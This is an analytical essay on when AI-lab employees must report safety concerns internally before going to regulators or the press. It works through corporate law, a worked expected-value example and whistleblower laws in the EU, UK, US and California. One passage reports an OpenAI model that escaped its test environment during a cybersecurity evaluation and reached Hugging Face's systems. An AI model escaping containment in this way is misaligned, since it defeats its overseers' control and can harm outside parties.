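Facebook had nine directors. The fund conceded that two of them could judge impartially, and Facebook did not argue that Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg or Marc Andreessen could. The fund therefore had to disqualify two of the remaining four, and it failed. It had alleged that Peter Thiel was Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor, and that Reed Hastings ran Netflix, which bought advertisements from Facebook. The Delaware Supreme Court required specific facts showing a tie strong enough to bias the director's judgement. A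 friendship, some business dealings or a shared belief that founders should keep control of their companies was not enough on its own.

Suppose Ruth's lab has seven directors. The chief executive cancelled the weapons test, a second director will receive a bonus if the model launches this quarter, and a third is the head of research, whom the chief executive can dismiss. The other four are outsiders who get on well with the chief executive. Three out of seven is less than half, so under Delaware's rule Ruth would have to write to the board. If she learned that one of the outsiders earned most of her income from a company the chief executive owned, the count would rise to four and Ruth would not have to write to the board.

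The safety committee does worse on the same questions. If its five members are all senior staff who answer to the chief executive, none of them is independent of him, and the committee is a captured channel for a complaint about his decision. If a team leader had cancelled the test, the same five people could probably judge the complaint fairly. Whether a committee is captured therefore depends on whom Ruth is complaining about. She should also check whether two channels share members. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reported that many members of the Safety and Security Committee OpenAI announced in 2024 were also board members. An employee who appealed from a committee like that to the board would be asking some of the same people again.

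The Delaware Supreme Court also distinguished the strength of a claim from the board's ability to consider it. Impartial directors might still decide not to sue over a strong claim. Ruth may have excellent evidence that the lab skipped the test, but that evidence does not show that the directors would ignore it.

Delaware's test is too lenient on a lab's board in one respect. The court counts a benefit against a director only if other shareholders do not share it equally, which makes sense when the possible victim is the company. But Ruth is worried about people outside the company. If a launch would make every shareholder richer, and every director holds shares, the directors all have the same interest in dismissing her concern, and the court would not count that interest against them.

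The requirement that half the board be compromised does not carry over well either. A board votes by majority, so a shareholder who wants it to sue needs a majority capable of voting fairly. Ruth may need only one director willing to ask, in a meeting, where the results are. But a shareholder has lawyers and public filings to work from, while Ruth may know almost nothing about the directors' finances, so it would be unfair to expect the same detail from her.

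The three questions also don't measure what the directors know. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that an information gap between a board and its senior managers can be extremely consequential. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted safety frameworks in 2023 that gave their boards a role in certain decisions, and that OpenAI's let the board overrule senior management. An unbiased board with that power could still approve a launch because nobody had told it about a missing test. Ruth's letter would then be more useful to the directors than to almost anyone outside, which is a good reason not to skip them. The paper suggests that an internal audit team, which checks a company's risk controls for the board, could receive such reports and take them to the directors.

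### A worked example

The exceptions for urgency, retaliation and lost evidence are matters of degree, and a simple calculation shows how they combine. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Let V be the value of averting the harm, and C the damage an external report does to the company and others. Let p be the chance that an internal report succeeds, and q the chance that an external report succeeds if Ruth makes it immediately. Reporting internally first has a chance r of leaving her unable to report externally later, perhaps because the lab cuts off her access. Waiting also reduces the external report's chance of success by a fraction d.

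If Ruth goes straight outside, the expected value is:

qV − C

If she reports inside first, and goes outside if that fails and she still can, it is:

pV + (1 − p)(1 − r)[q(1 − d)V − C]

Suppose V = 100, C = 10, q = 0.4, r = 0.3 and d = 0.25. Going straight outside is worth 40 − 10, or 30. After a failed internal report, d reduces the 40 to 30, so an external report would be worth 30 − 10, or 20. Ruth has a 70 percent chance of still being able to make it, so its expected value is 14. Reporting inside first is worth 100p + 14(1 − p), or 14 + 86p. This exceeds 30 only if p is more than about 0.19, so Ruth should start inside if she thinks the internal report has at least a one in five chance of working.

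The threshold moves as the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Reporting inside first is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Waiting costs nothing (d = 0) | 0.11 |
| No risk of losing the outside route (r = 0) | 0.13 |
| Reporting inside always closes the outside route (r = 1) | 0.30 |
| A less costly external report, such as a confidential one to a regulator (C = 2) | 0.23 |
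| An external report is very likely to work (q = 0.8) | 0.54 |

If r and d are both zero, reporting inside first is never worse than going straight outside, however small p is, because Ruth can try the channel, fail and still go outside with the same prospects as before. In this calculation, low odds of success justify skipping a channel only if trying it also carries some danger.

Skipping a channel can also be the better choice when the channel isn't futile. If p is 0.15, reporting inside first is worth 26.9, so Ruth does better to go straight outside, although few people would call a channel with a 15 percent chance of success futile. International lawyers have argued over a similar threshold. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on diplomatic protection* require an injured person to exhaust the remedies in the country responsible before her own government can bring an international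 claim for her. In a history of the futility exception to that rule, Mollengarden weighs "obvious futility" against the less demanding standard of "no reasonable possibility". A 15 percent chance would probably meet neither standard. If Ruth skips the channel, she should give her real reasons, the delay and the risk of losing her evidence, rather than claim that nobody would have listened.

The calculation assumes that the danger is real. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that Ruth has misread the log, and that an internal report would always reveal such a mistake. Going straight outside is then worth only 0.5 × 40 − 10, or 10, because an outside report does the same damage whether or not she is right. Reporting inside first is worth half as much as before, or 7 + 43p, so the threshold for p drops from 0.19 to about 0.07. An employee who is unsure of her facts should therefore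 be much less willing to skip a channel than one who is sure of them but distrusts her employer.

The calculation also omits Ruth's own losses. She could lose her job, her shares or, if she is a foreign national, her right to stay in the country. Since that could happen whichever route she takes, only the difference between the two routes should affect her choice. No formula determines how she should weigh her career against a danger to strangers. The calculation also leaves out anything she owes the firm. If she promised to keep its secrets, or owes her colleagues a chance to explain themselves, she might have to report internally first even when the calculation slightly favors going outside.

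The calculation also leaves out any benefit of waiting. A written refusal from Compliance might make a journalist take her more seriously, which would make a later report more likely to work than an immediate one. And she has to guess every number. If she estimates that p is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the answer could go either way, and learning more about the channel would help her more than refining the arithmetic.

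### The "Right to Warn" letter

An employee could avoid guessing p if everyone agreed in advance on what makes a channel good. The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was an attempt at such an agreement. Its 13 signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. The first would end agreements that forbid criticizing a company over risk, and stop companies from punishing critics through their vested shares. The second would create an anonymous process for raising concerns, and the third would support a culture of open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected.

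Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Employees would be expected not to release confidential information unnecessarily, and they would have to start with the company's process only if it were adequate.

The signatories defined an adequate process as one that is anonymous and reaches the board, regulators and independent experts, so an employee can check most of it without predicting how anyone will respond. Under the principle, she also has to do less than De George required, since even the ideal process delivers her concern to people outside the company from the start. William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the aim was to let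 people address concerns without having to trust the company to handle them by itself. He also distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Ruth could reveal that a test was missing without revealing how to build the model.

TIME reported that 11 of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and that six signed anonymously. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This suggests that they did not want to rely on the company's goodwill, though it does not prove that the company would have punished them.

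Some people who shared the signatories' worries about AI still criticised the letter. Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, called its focus on legal protections necessary but disappointing in *The Open Letter*. He wanted the signatories to have the courage to speak about the dangers themselves. He granted that they might lose everything by doing so, but thought the world would be safer if they did. His criticism is partly right about anyone who already knew of a specific and grave danger, since such a person should not wait for a company to adopt four principles, but it is less persuasive about employees who wanted to be able to report a danger they might discover later.

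The fourth principle is ambiguous in a way that Hammond did not press. "After other processes have failed" can mean that nobody answered, or that somebody competent answered and the employee disagreed. The letter does not specify which, or who decides. The principle also seems to give employees too much freedom when a process is nearly adequate. Suppose a lab has a trusted anonymous route to its board and to a regulator, but has not yet chosen an independent organisation. Read literally, the principle would let the lab's employees take any concern about risk straight to the public, even one that the board could settle in a day. Under a better rule, a missing part would justify going public only if it mattered to the concern.

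### Persuading oneself that a channel is futile

One objection to any exception that depends on the employee's judgement is that people who want to go public can persuade themselves that nobody inside would listen. They may be angry, enjoy the thought of being proved right, or dread an awkward meeting. Even an employee without such motives sees a distorted sample of past complaints, because colleagues talk about the ones that went badly, while a problem that someone quietly fixed may never become known. *How to design an AI ethics board* mentions anecdotal evidence that whistleblowing inside large AI companies has sometimes succeeded. And if a hundred employees each estimate whether the board would listen, the most pessimistic of them will be the first to call a journalist, by the same reasoning as in the unilateralist's curse.

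The usual reply is that the employee's belief must be reasonable, which is a stricter standard than sincerity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that lawmakers might draw on the idea of "good faith" reporting, as in cybersecurity, when they decide which disclosures to protect. Good faith may be enough to protect someone from dismissal, since a company should not punish honest mistakes, but it is not enough to justify skipping a channel, because an honest person may have no evidence. A reasonable belief needs facts behind it. For example, an employee might have good enough reason to skip a committee if the executive who cancelled the test chairs it and its other four members report to him. A general belief that management only cares about money would not be enough.

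She should also write those facts down before she reports outside the company. Her note should be dated and record whom she considered telling, what she knew about them and why she decided against it. Such a note is hard to invent afterwards, and writing it may show her how little evidence she has. It need not include copies of confidential files, which could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. Because she chooses what goes into the note, it can make a biased judgement look careful. She can reduce that risk by showing her reasoning to someone who has no wish to see the story published, such as her own lawyer, and asking which internal channel that person would have tried.

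How much evidence an employee needs before skipping an internal channel should depend on what she plans to do next. A confidential report to a regulator does limited damage if she is wrong about the board, so she needs only fairly modest evidence to skip the board. Before giving the same material to a newspaper, she should have specific evidence against each channel that could have dealt with the problem in time. This evidence is hard for one employee to gather, especially when the lab controls most of the information about how its channels work. A lab that tells staff who sits on its committees and what became of earlier reports can much more easily refute an unfounded claim that reporting internally was futile. A lab that keeps all of this secret has less cause to complain when an employee's reasonable guess about its channels is wrong.

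## What do whistleblower laws require before someone goes outside?

Few whistleblower laws require an employee to report inside the company before she tells a regulator. Many set further conditions for telling a journalist, which often depend on whom she told first. These laws settle whether her employer may punish her for reporting, which is a narrower question than the ethical accounts address. Ruth could have good moral reasons to skip a channel and still lose in court, or she could win in court after making a report that she should have checked with a colleague.

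### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own law. Article 10 lets employees report to a public authority directly or after reporting internally. Article 7 requires governments to encourage employees to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. Employees who go directly to the authority despite this encouragement are still protected.

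The directive also requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential, and to appoint an impartial person or department to follow up. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why. Compliance told Ruth only that the right people had made the launch decision, which would probably have fallen short of this standard because it gave no reasons. A public authority also has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six months in justified cases.

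Article 15 makes it harder to go public. It protects an employee who goes public after reporting to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, if nobody took appropriate action in time. An internal report alone does not meet this condition, however badly the company handled it. Suppose Ruth reports internally on 1 March, receives an acknowledgement on 8 March and hears nothing more. The company's deadline passes on 8 June. To go to a newspaper under this rule, she would then have to report to the authority and wait until about September, or December in a justified case. If she had started with the authority, she could have gone public three months earlier. Under the ordinary European rule, then, exhausting internal channels is neither necessary nor sufficient for going public.

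Two exceptions let Ruth go public at once. One applies if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. A week before the launch, she could rely on it if she had grounds to think the model might really help someone make a biological weapon. A gap in the test records would probably not be enough.

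The other exception applies if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or have a "low prospect" of getting the breach addressed, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company. A low prospect is probably easier to show than the futility that courts require prisoners and shareholders to show. But the test is whether the authority is likely to address the breach, so if the chief executive controls the safety committee and the board, Ruth has a good reason to skip both, but not to skip an honest regulator.

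The directive protects an employee who had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true, even if she was wrong. If she suffers harm at work after reporting, Article 21 presumes that the employer was retaliating, and the employer has to prove otherwise. Her report must still concern a breach, which the directive defines as an act that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of EU rules in the areas it covers. This excludes dangers that no EU rule addresses. She can report a breach that is very likely to happen, so she need not wait for the launch.

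On 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act closed part of that gap by extending the directive to reports of infringements of the act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they find, so skipping a weapons test could be an infringement. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Until August 2026, the directive protected people who used the tool only if their report also concerned a subject it already covered, such as product safety. Article 6 of the directive now gives people who report infringements of the act to an EU office the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

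EU whistleblower protection works through the national laws of member states. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but French or Irish employment law would probably not help her if her American employer dismissed her for it.

### The Strasbourg cases

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has come closer to De George's rule. It hears claims that a state has violated someone's rights, including claims that national courts failed to protect an employee's freedom of expression against a private employer.

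In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the prosecutor general's office had dismissed Guja, the head of its press department, for giving a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians were pressuring prosecutors in a case against police officers. The court held that an employee should first tell a superior or another competent body, and go public only as a last resort, when telling them is clearly impracticable. It also weighed the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the damage the disclosure did, the employee's motive and the severity of the punishment. It excused Guja because no rule set out a procedure for reporting such a problem, and because the prosecutor general had known about the letters for months and had shown no sign of responding to the pressure.

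*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) concerned a nurse at a Berlin nursing home who repeatedly told her managers that staff shortages were endangering patients. Her lawyer also wrote to them. She then filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of fraud, and the company dismissed her. The German government objected that she had never alleged fraud internally. The court held that telling her managers the facts was enough, and it saw no good evidence that further internal complaints would have worked. By the same reasoning, Ruth's internal report would still count if she had described the missing test as a safety concern and only later learned that its absence broke the law.

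In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the court said that an employee may go outside without first reporting internally if the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if her information concerns the very essence of what her employer does. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist documents showing how multinational companies arranged their taxes in Luxembourg. The arrangements were lawful, and preparing them was part of the firm's normal business. Halet met the last condition, since his managers could hardly have corrected a practice that clients were paying them for.

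The case matters for AI labs because it covers lawful conduct. The court recognised a public interest in hearing about legal practices that are reprehensible or that raise a serious public debate, though it gave both less weight than illegal acts. An employee who believes that her lab should not be building such powerful models at all is in a position much like Halet's, because she objects to the company's business itself. Ruth's position is different because her lab could run the test it promised without changing its business. The court would therefore probably expect her to ask for the test internally first, unless the channel was unreliable or she was likely to face retaliation.

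### The United Kingdom

British law requires more of a worker when she reports to someone further removed from her employer. Sections 43B to 43H of the Employment Rights Act 1996 set out the rules, which apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London. The worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of failure, such as a danger to anyone's health or safety. The conduct causing the danger need not be illegal.

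With that belief, she can safely tell her employer under section 43C or her own lawyer under section 43D. Section 43E covers reports to a government minister, but only from staff of certain public bodies. Section 43F lets her go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on a government list, without telling her employer first. The matter must fall within that person's remit, and she must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true.

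Section 43G governs wider disclosure, for example to a newspaper. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must satisfy one of these conditions:

1. She reasonably believes that her employer will treat her badly if she tells it or a prescribed person.
2. No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that telling her employer would probably lead someone to conceal or destroy the evidence.
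3. She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

Going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. An employment tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the failure is and whether it is continuing. If the worker had made an earlier report, the tribunal also considers what the recipient of that report did or could reasonably have been expected to do, and whether the worker followed the employer's procedure.

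In London, Ruth's message to Compliance would satisfy condition 3, so she could go to a newspaper without first going to a regulator, which the European directive would not normally allow. She still could not safely call a journalist the same afternoon, because a tribunal would ask whether she had given the lab a fair chance to find the results. But if Compliance refused to look and the launch was two days away, she would have a good argument that waiting was unreasonable.

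Section 43H removes those three conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious". She must still believe her information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and be reasonable in going public. Help with making a biological weapon would surely be serious enough. A missing test record is a less clear case, since the results might be in another folder.

### The American securities rules

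In the United States, no general law protects private-sector employees who report AI dangers, so lab staff have to use laws written for other purposes. Securities law may help if a lab has misled its investors. If Ruth's lab told investors that it tests every model for weapons risks, the missing test may be evidence that the lab made a false statement. She could report that to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the financial markets.

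Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. When the agency wrote its rules in 2011, businesses asked it to make internal reporting compulsory, but it chose to encourage it with a financial incentive instead. If an employee reports internally and then takes the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. If Ruth tells Compliance on 1 March and the SEC on 20 June, 111 days later, she counts as having reported before a colleague who went to the SEC in April. The SEC can also pay her more for having used the company's compliance system.

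The rules are stricter for directors, officers, and compliance and audit staff, whose job is often to receive such reports. They can usually claim an award only if they first told senior people responsible for oversight, or a supervisor, and then waited 120 days. They don't have to wait if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. An employee who breaks this rule loses the award but is still protected against retaliation.

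In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court weakened the incentive to report internally first. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, said it had fired him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC. The court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank could not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. It also requires a complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days, which Somers had not filed. Dodd-Frank lets an employee who has reported to the SEC sue directly in federal court, allows at least six years to do so, and doubles back pay.

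These rules therefore give an employee a financial reason to report internally first, but also a legal risk if she does. Ruth would keep her place in the queue for an award between 1 March and 20 June, but if the lab fired her in April for complaining to Compliance, she could not sue under Dodd-Frank. If she had told the SEC first, the act would protect her even against retaliation for a later report to her manager. A careful lawyer would probably advise her to tell the SEC first, or to tell the SEC and Compliance on the same day. Under De George's condition 3, she would have to work her way up to the board first, with less protection at each step than if she had already told the SEC.

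The ruling is bad for companies too. An employer that wants to hear about problems early would prefer its staff to be fully protected when they report internally, but since 2018 cautious employees have had a reason to go to the government before telling their managers.

### New York's internal-first rule

American states differ in the concerns they protect. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* contrasts California, whose general law protects reports of illegal acts, with New York, whose law also covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety. New York is unusual in another way, because section 740 of its Labor Law contains an internal-first condition. To have protection when she reports to a public body, an employee must first make a good-faith effort to bring the matter to a supervisor's attention. The law excuses her in five situations:

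- The danger to public health or safety is imminent and serious.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
- The conduct could be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to her or someone else.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

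The last excuse applies when reporting internally would be futile, but it is narrow. Ruth could use it if her supervisor had been in the meeting that cancelled the test and had defended the decision, but a general suspicion that managers never listen would not be enough. Ordinary retaliation is not an excuse, so an employee who expects to lose her job still has to tell a supervisor unless another excuse applies. The condition is easy to meet, since the employee has to tell only one supervisor and does not have to go on to the compliance department or the board.

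### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *SB 53* has no internal-first condition. It forbids a frontier developer, defined mainly by the computing power used to train its models, to retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling any of the following:

- the state's attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over her
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

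Ruth needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act's list of recipients does not include journalists, and the act has no equivalent of Europe's emergency exception for going public. The list also leaves out some people inside the company, such as a friend on another team who has no power to investigate. A board member who isn't an employee would have to count as a person with authority over her, which seems a natural reading, though the act does not mention directors there.

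Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must run the act's anonymous internal process. They must provide monthly updates on both the investigation and the company's response, and brief officers and directors every quarter. At a lab that obeys the act, an employee who cannot reach the board herself can expect the directors to receive her report within about three months, even if the compliance department would prefer not to pass it on. But the act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so a company could comply for a year by writing each month that it was still investigating.

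If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share her report with that person. But the rule does not forbid anyone to show him the report, and it does not keep him or people who work for him out of the investigation. Suppose Ruth names the executive who cancelled the weapons test, and the head of compliance reports to him. The company could let the head of compliance investigate and still follow the rule. Ruth would have a better objection under the European directive's requirement of an impartial person.

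An employee can use the internal process if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with weak evidence might therefore send a report that the company must accept, yet not qualify for this protection if someone works out who she is.

Critics have objected most to the act's definition of a covered employee. The act covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A bill analysis from the California Legislature dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September 2025,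 less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. The definition could exclude a security engineer or product manager who happens to notice the missing test, although such people may have less to lose by reporting it than safety staff who answer to the executive in charge.

"Illusion" is too strong for some of these cases. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who tell a government agency, or a manager with power over them, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the product manager could report the missing test under section 1102.5. She would lose protection if the danger were lawful, because section 1102.5 does not cover lawful dangers and SB 53 covers only catastrophic ones reported by people in safety roles.

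Other assessments of the act are more favourable. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is critical overall but credits the act with recognising that staff need a secure channel and should know their rights. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that the act applies to contracts as well as internal policies, so a lab cannot avoid it through a broad confidentiality agreement. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order during the case, which could matter more to an engineer trying to stop a launch than compensation several years later.

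### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover AI workers nationwide, including former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, and to a supervisor or anyone else at the company whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. Workers would not have to report internally first, but those who reported only internally would still be protected, unlike Somers. A worker who won her case would get her job back with double back pay and compensation, and her employer could not use a contract to force her into private arbitration first.

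The bill would cover violations of federal law and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Under the bill, she would not have to identify a broken law, and the danger would not have to reach California's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

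The phrase about failing to respond could partly restore the internal-first condition. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group, they argue that a worker would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any reaction. A cautious worker might also report inside first just to create a record of the failure, because it is hard to say that a company failed to respond to a danger it had not heard about. The bill softens the problem by protecting her when she reports conduct she "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she could be wrong about the quality of the response and still be protected. If the company already knew of the danger, as Ruth's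 lab would if an executive had cancelled the test, she could also argue that its failure began before she said anything.

Gitau and colleagues found other gaps in the bill. It does not cover violations of state law, so Ruth could not rely on her lab's breach of SB 53 and would have to show the danger itself. Researchers at an outside organisation that tests a lab's models under a partnership may not count as the lab's workers. The bill also does not protect workers who go public. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting them when internal or external reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would be close to Article 15 of the European directive, except that a failed internal report could be enough.

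Congress has moved slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the same day. In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* still showed no later action, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored the bill. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support.

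The bill's best chance of passing may be as part of a larger law. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The protections will become law this way only if the final text includes them, and Congress had not finished the bill by early December 2026.

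A separate proposal, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*, describe it as a discussion draft that would override certain state AI laws. Its effect on lab staff would depend partly on whether it left California's protections in place. In September, St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

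### The rules compared

| Law and recipient | Must she report inside first? | What excuses her if she does not? | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, to an authority | No | She needs no excuse | Only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| EU directive, to the public | No, but she must normally go to an authority first | For skipping the authority: imminent or manifest danger, risk of retaliation, or a low prospect of action | Only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
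| European Court of Human Rights, to the public | Normally, or to another competent body | An unreliable or ineffective channel, likely retaliation, or a concern about the employer's core business | Yes, but with less weight than illegal conduct |
| United Kingdom, to a prescribed regulator | No | She needs no excuse | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety |
| United Kingdom, to the press | Normally, or to a regulator | Expected ill-treatment, likely loss of evidence where no regulator covers the matter, or an exceptionally serious failure | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety |
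| US Dodd-Frank Act, to the SEC | No, and an internal report alone gives her no protection | She needs no excuse, though compliance staff and some others must usually wait 120 days for an award | No |
| New York, to a public body | Yes, to one supervisor | Imminent danger, likely concealment, danger to a minor, physical harm, or a supervisor who knows and will not act | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific |
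| California's SB 53, to the attorney general or a federal authority | No | She needs no excuse | Only catastrophic risks, and only for staff in safety roles |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law), to government or Congress | No | She needs no excuse | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |

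## Does a refusal from management exhaust the channel?

Whistleblower laws mostly regulate when a reply must come and give much less guidance on what makes it good enough, so an employee who dislikes the answer to her report usually has to judge it herself. De George's third condition makes her own satisfaction the test. This is a poor test because a stubborn employee would never be satisfied, while a timid one might accept a vague assurance. It is better to ask whether the report achieved its purpose, which is to get the problem fixed or to show the employee why she is mistaken.

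### What counts as an answer

If Ruth's lab runs the missing weapons test before the launch and shows her reassuring results, her concern is resolved, even if the executive who cancelled the test keeps his job. Partial fixes, such as a shortened test or a promise to run the full one a month after the launch, are harder to judge. Ruth should compare the danger that remains with the one she reported. If most of it remains, the lab has refused, even if it offered a partial fix.

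A bare refusal, one given without reasons, may still be evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ruth thinks there is an even chance that the lab skipped the test. She puts the chance of a bare refusal at 60 percent if the lab skipped the test, but at 20 percent if the lab ran it, because Compliance could then easily show her the results. A bare refusal should therefore raise her estimate that the lab skipped the test to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. At a lab that never explains anything, the two chances would be equal and the refusal would not change her estimate. Either way, it gives her no reason to think she was wrong. She should ask once for the reasons, because the person who replied may simply have been in a hurry. After a second bare refusal, she has exhausted that channel, though not necessarily the ones above it.

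Sometimes management refers Ruth to somebody else. She should follow the referral if the new person can act, since large companies divide up their work. But a company can pass a concern around indefinitely, so once a referral leads her back to someone who has already referred her elsewhere, she can treat it as a refusal.

How long Ruth must wait before treating silence as a refusal depends on the danger, whatever deadline the law or company policy sets. The launch is on Friday, so she can write on Monday to explain why she needs an answer by Wednesday. If she gets no answer by then, she has given that channel a chance to stop this launch.

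### Reasoned refusals

Management's answer is hardest to judge when it is a good one but Ruth disagrees with it. Suppose the head of testing, who had no part in the decision, reads Ruth's evidence and replies that the final model differs from the tested version only in tone, so the earlier results still hold. Ruth isn't convinced, because further training has sometimes brought back abilities that earlier training suppressed.

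On one view, the refusal settles the matter. Ruth wanted a competent and impartial person to check her reasoning, and she got one. Experts often disagree, and somebody has to decide. If every expert who lost an argument could take it to a newspaper, managers would stop sharing their reasoning with staff, and the internal check that catches false alarms would disappear. The head of testing has also seen the same log and knows more about testing, so the disagreement should make Ruth less sure than she was on Monday.

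The opposing view is that a company can't settle by itself whether other people should bear a risk. *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, describes engineering as an experiment on society and argues that the people it affects should be able to give informed consent, as patients do in a medical trial. The lab's shareholders and staff gain from an early launch, but the victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers who had never heard of the test, and a careful memo from the head of testing doesn't give them a say.

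Taken literally, the view that a company needs consent from everyone its products might harm would forbid almost everything, because no company can get it. Regulators and legislators have to stand in for those people. A leak to a newspaper also informs the public without getting anyone's consent.

Each view is right about a different kind of refusal. The head of testing made a factual claim, that the earlier results carry over, and she is better placed to judge it than the public is. Ruth should accept that answer unless she has a specific objection that the head of testing did not consider, and in that case she should send her the objection. But suppose the head of testing had replied that the model had a 3 percent chance of helping a terrorist, and that the lab thought this acceptable given the competition. She may know the odds better than anyone, but she has no special authority on whether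 strangers should bear that risk. This refusal would end the discussion inside the company, and Ruth would be free to take her concern to a body that acts for the people at risk, starting with a regulator if there is one.

Most refusals mix a factual claim about the model's safety with a value judgement, since calling a model "safe enough" always involves judging how much safety is enough. A published safety framework helps because, if the lab announced its limit in advance and the model is within it, outsiders have at least had a chance to object to that limit. They have had no such chance if managers quietly moved the limit to fit the model.

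### The *Challenger* decision

The engineers who objected to launching *Challenger* got a hearing and an answer with reasons. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues at the booster maker, Morton Thiokol, spoke by telephone with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest previous launch, and the forecast for the morning was far colder. Their data were not decisive, because hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch in warm weather. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, challenged their conclusion.

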